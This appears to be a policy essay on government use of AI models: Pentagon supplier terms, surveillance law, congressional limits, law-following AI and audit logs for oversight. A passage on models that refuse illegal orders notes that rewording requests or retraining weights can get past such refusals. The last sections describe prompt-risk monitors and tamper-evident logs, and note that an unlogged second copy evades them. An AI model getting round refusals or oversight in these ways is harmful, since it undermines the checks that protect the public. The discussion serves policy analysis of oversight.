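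The public descriptions of the French agreement explain where the models will run but mention no limits on their use. The Pentagon's announcement says the models are for "lawful operational use" but doesn't say whose machines hold the weights. RCPmag's *Pentagon Broadens AI Partnerships* (2026) calls that phrase more flexible than the terms Anthropic sought.

Google's terms are a little clearer than those of most Pentagon suppliers. Fudan University cites a Reuters report, based on The Information, that Google's classified agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" and also contains some restrictive language. This account is third-hand, but it suggests that Google accepted the Pentagon's clause.

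Mistral may never have asked for usage limits, or they may be in an unpublished contract. The partners say they want independence from foreign suppliers. When the French Ministry of the Armed Forces described the planned partnership in March 2025, it spoke of technological sovereignty and listed "embedded" models, which run on the equipment itself, among the research subjects. OpenAI has ruled out that kind of deployment in its Pentagon agreement.

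This aim could give Mistral some leverage. France could replace Mistral's models with Llama, which Meta had cleared for French defence use three months before the agreement, but France would then depend on an American company for new models. However, Mistral has a strong reason not to use this leverage, because a reputation for restricting its own country's army would make it less appealing as a sovereign supplier.

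Britain's permission to use Llama for defence is a different kind of arrangement because British agencies could download the model themselves, so Meta did not have to deliver anything.

### Suing a foreign state

A developer that wants to enforce a licence against a foreign government faces sovereign immunity, the rule that one state's courts generally do not judge another state. The US government has consented by statute to some claims for money, but under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 a foreign state is immune from suit in American courts unless an exception applies. The exceptions include waiver of immunity and commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. Meta could argue that accepting a software licence is commercial, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that courts should look at the nature of an act rather than its purpose. China could reply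 that the real complaint concerns military research in Beijing, and that a researcher who clicked "I Accept" had no authority to waive the state's immunity. Meta could avoid American immunity rules by suing in China, but it would then have to ask a Chinese court to restrain the Chinese military.

Mistral, a French company, could sue the French government in French courts without facing foreign-state immunity. An American developer that delivers closed weights to an ally can ask the ally to waive immunity in the contract and to accept arbitration in a neutral country. These terms would make it easier to win compensation but would not help much in recovering the model, because the ally would normally keep it on computers at home, beyond the reach of American courts. American law also generally protects a foreign military's computers in the United States from seizure.

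## Who should decide what a government's copy may do?

Elected officials have the best claim to decide how a government uses its copy of a model, but the laws that limit them don't cover much of what a model makes possible. Congress could close that gap but had not done so by 1 December 2026. Until it does, a developer's usage limits do some good, although the developer is unelected and usually can't tell whether the government is following them.

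### Law as the only limit

The Pentagon holds that a supplier should not forbid what the law allows. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the government before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Thayer, a senior fellow there, argues that the terms of war belong to "those most accountable to the American people", not to "profit-seeking corporations". He would let a company turn down the government's business, but he objects to one that becomes part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

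The war in Ukraine offers a better example of such a veto than Claude does. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Voters in Ukraine and the United States had no say in his decision. SpaceX now also supplies AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

Anthropic's limits were different because the customer knew about them from the start. Rosen writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, a comment published by Oxford University, that the administration accepted them when it awarded the July 2025 contract. Amodei agrees that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and says Anthropic never objected to a particular operation. So both sides accept that a developer may refuse to sell and that the Pentagon makes military decisions. They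 disagree about whether the developer may attach conditions to a sale.

The Pentagon also argues that the conditions are unnecessary because its own guidelines already prohibit using AI for mass surveillance or letting it decide autonomously to kill someone, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. If so, agreeing to Anthropic's two limits would have restricted it little in practice. But it would have given a supplier standing to argue about what counts as "mass" surveillance, and a department could reasonably want to keep that argument inside the government. The weakness in the Pentagon's position is that it can rewrite its own guidelines. Rosen points out that even Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous weapons, is internal policy rather than statute.

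### Does surveillance law cover what a model can do?

"Any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT filed with a brief in Anthropic's appeal, describes how far the law protects people when the government buys data.

Some phone apps contain code that sends their users' locations to a broker, which sells them. One broker, X-Mode, collected data from a weather app and a popular Muslim prayer app, among others, and sold it to US military customers. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, acknowledged in a 2021 memo that it had been buying the locations of American phones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search them. US Special Operations Command bought a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones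 inside it and follow one of them elsewhere.

No judge has to approve an agency's purchase of personal data. The main statute on stored communications, from 1986, restricts what phone and internet companies may hand to the government, but it doesn't stop an agency from buying similar records from a broker. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant when police obtain a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that the ruling did not apply to data it buys.

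The ACLU and CDT support Anthropic, and many of the examples in their brief are more than five years old. Still, the agencies' data purchases are well documented, partly in their own letters and memos. The brief argues that language models make it practical to profile Americans in bulk, but it does not show that the Pentagon has used one to do so. Purchased location histories, for example, often come without names, and a model can match names to phones much faster than people can.

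The cost of labour used to limit such programmes even where the law didn't. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to compile one person's profile and works 2,000 hours a year. A million profiles would then take:

1,000,000 × 2 ÷ 2,000 = 1,000 years of one analyst's work

Few agencies would spare a thousand analysts for a year to do that. With a model, the same programme might need a handful of people and some computing time. The two hours are a guess, but the conclusion would hold at twenty minutes. "Lawful" is therefore a weak limit on surveillance, because legislators wrote the law when monitoring everyone was too expensive.

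Existing law is a stronger limit on weapons. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, however the attacker chooses targets. The difficulty is telling whether an AI system can comply.

### What the developer knows

Anthropic's argument on weapons is that a manufacturer that knows its product fails in some conditions shouldn't sell it for work where failure kills people. Amodei doesn't oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He calls partly autonomous ones vital to Ukraine and thinks fully autonomous ones may become critical. He says Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon make the company's models reliable enough, but the Pentagon didn't accept.

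Employees of OpenAI and Google have backed Anthropic in court. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have done the same. They told the court that the company's stance strengthens America's lead in AI and fits Catholic teaching.

The best reply is that the Pentagon can measure reliability too. It tests weapons, knows the conditions in which it will use them and answers for the result. A commander facing a swarm of drones may sensibly prefer an unreliable defence to none, and a developer is badly placed to make that choice. This reply depends on good testing. The 2027 request cut the proposed budget of the Pentagon's testing office by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons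 Rules* (2026). That cut makes it harder to rely on the department's own judgement.

The ban on surveillance is a political judgement, and arguments about reliability do not justify it. Anthropic may see sooner than legislators what a model can do with purchased data. That gives it a reason to warn them, but only a temporary reason to decide for them.

### Is a private veto more accountable than a public one?

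People can hold someone accountable for a decision only if they find out about it and can respond. Voters can remove a president, but they can't react to a classified programme they don't know about. Customers and employees can leave a developer, but its government contracts are mostly secret too. Rosen notes that OpenAI negotiated its safeguards in a hurry, behind closed doors and without congressional oversight.

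Companies also choose whom to protect. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's terms prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners, as Rosen observes. Foreigners, such as German or Japanese citizens, also cannot vote in the United States.

A private veto is less dangerous than government control in one way, because a developer can only keep its own product out of a programme and can't order anyone's surveillance or arrest. But the veto is also a weak safeguard, because the government can go to a competitor. Public officials could be far more accountable than Amodei or Musk, but only if people outside the chain of command can see what officials do with the model, and few currently can.

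### Limits written by Congress

Rosen argues that contracts can't replace public rules for military AI. If Congress forbids a use, contracts that allow "any lawful use" no longer permit it. The ban also covers every supplier and every open-weight model, so no company has to negotiate for it or risk exclusion for insisting on it. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, says the clash with Anthropic might not have happened if such limits had already been law.

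Several members of Congress proposed limits in 2026. The table draws on the Arms Control Association and Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026).

| Proposal | What it would do | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | Ban autonomous killing without human authorisation, domestic mass surveillance with AI, and AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Introduced in March, not enacted |
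| Representative Liccardo's amendment to the Defense Production Act | Stop agencies from retaliating against companies that limit how customers use their products | Failed in March on party lines |
| Senator Gillibrand's bill | Ban AI in targeting nuclear weapons | Introduced on 2 June; the Senate committee left this ban out |
| Senators Reed and Coons's bill | Require human judgement over the use of force | Introduced on 8 June; the Senate committee adopted most of it |
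| The committee's text in the annual defence bill | Combine the Reed and Coons bill with parts of others | Finished on 10 June; final bill still pending on 1 December |

The committee's text is the most important of these, because Republicans accepted it and Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year. It would require a way for human operators to supervise and stop a system, records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses. It would allow only a human to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The committee's text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

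However, the Arms Control Association says the text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Congress may therefore add the least detail on surveillance, where existing law is weakest, and the most on weapons, where the Pentagon already has a directive.

Requiring a human decision may also achieve less than it appears to. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional human-rights commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said AI has shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. An officer who supervises several systems may have neither the time nor the information to reject a bad recommendation. If a model proposes 60 targets in an hour and one officer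 must approve them all, the officer has about a minute for each. A useful statute would have to address the time and evidence that go into an approval.

It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. In mid-November, Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the defence bill together with military spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) said both faced a complicated future. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) still listed chip export provisions that members hoped to attach.

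Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). He could reintroduce his framework if the final bill drops it, but the Democrats' majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

### A copy that refuses illegal orders

Congress can forbid a use of the model, but the ban works only if people obey it. Abuses of power have usually required the cooperation of many people, and some of them have refused. In August 1991, a KGB commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed.

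In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers and officials. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers train AI agents to refuse illegal orders, unlike "AI henchmen", which would break the law for whoever gives the orders. Amodei expresses a similar worry when he says that fully autonomous weapons can't be relied on to show the judgement that professional troops do.

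The thousand analysts from the earlier example make the point clearer. Suppose the profiling is illegal and each analyst has a 1 in 500 chance of refusing openly or telling an outsider. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is:

0.998^1,000 ≈ 0.14

If a model does the work and only five people know, the chance that all five go along rises to 0.998^5, or about 0.99. People don't decide independently, since leaders pick loyal staff and one refusal can encourage others, but the number of people who must go along clearly matters. Running a thousand copies of one model does not restore the safeguard, because the copies share the same training and will mostly make the same choice.

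A model that refuses only illegal orders is compatible with the Pentagon's demand for every lawful use, but there are practical objections to it. The model can't check whether a warrant exists or whether government lawyers have approved a programme in a secret opinion. If it accepted every claim of approval, users could get illegal orders carried out by making false claims, but rejecting all such claims would obstruct legitimate work. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same commission that small changes in the input can substantially change such systems' output. A user might therefore get past a refusal by rewording the request.

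An agency that can open the weights can also cheaply retrain the model not to refuse, and an agency that can't may switch to a more obedient model. But retraining requires a technician, who then knows what is happening, and it leaves an altered file. Trained refusals would be worth having for flagrant cases, such as an order to arrest the members of an opposition party, but they would not prevent legal surveillance.

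### Logs, audits and inspectors general

Several proposals, including the committee's on targeting records, would leave decisions with the government but let someone else check them. Chapa also wants policymakers to ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards, though he warns that it is hard to reconstruct why a complex system made a particular recommendation.

An agency could keep a log of who sent each prompt, when, what the model answered and which version of the weights produced the answer. To stop anyone from quietly editing it, each entry can carry a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the fingerprint before it:

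new fingerprint = fingerprint of (new entry, previous fingerprint)

Altering an old entry would therefore invalidate every fingerprint after it. The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog who also reports to Congress, could store the latest fingerprint each day and later check that the log still matches. An inspector with the whole log could also notice mass profiling in which each prompt looks harmless on its own. The system can't reveal a second copy of the model that the agency runs without logging.

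An even easier first step would be for the Pentagon to send the high scores from any monitor that scores prompts for risk to the inspector general, which it could do without showing a supplier anything. The monitor on its copies of Claude already scored prompts this way.

Inspectors with security clearances could also compare the weights with the file the developer delivered and test whether the model still refuses clearly illegal requests. If commanders fear a refusal in an emergency, the agency could keep a less restricted copy that runs only when two named officials approve, and notify the inspectors each time. This would keep companies from blocking an operation without letting any one person remove the limits. Davidson and colleagues suggest spreading control more widely by buying military AI from several suppliers and letting no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

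All of this depends on inspectors whom the president can't easily remove. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025. The Pentagon inspector's office has kept producing critical work. According to Military Times, it found in May 2026 that the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that the programme's senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Federal law requires the Pentagon to run a centre for protecting civilians as part of that effort, but this duty evidently wasn't enough to sustain the wider programme.

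The Pentagon could introduce logs and inspections by directive, without Congress, but a later secretary could cancel them just as easily. A statute would last longer, particularly if it funded the inspectors and required them to report to the armed services and intelligence committees. Those committees can receive classified findings, which a developer, a court or a newspaper usually can't. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats have signalled that their oversight agenda will include agencies' use of AI surveillance tools, and Democrats could ask for such logs at their first hearings. If the agencies have kept none, the committees would have to rely on what officials remember and choose to tell them.
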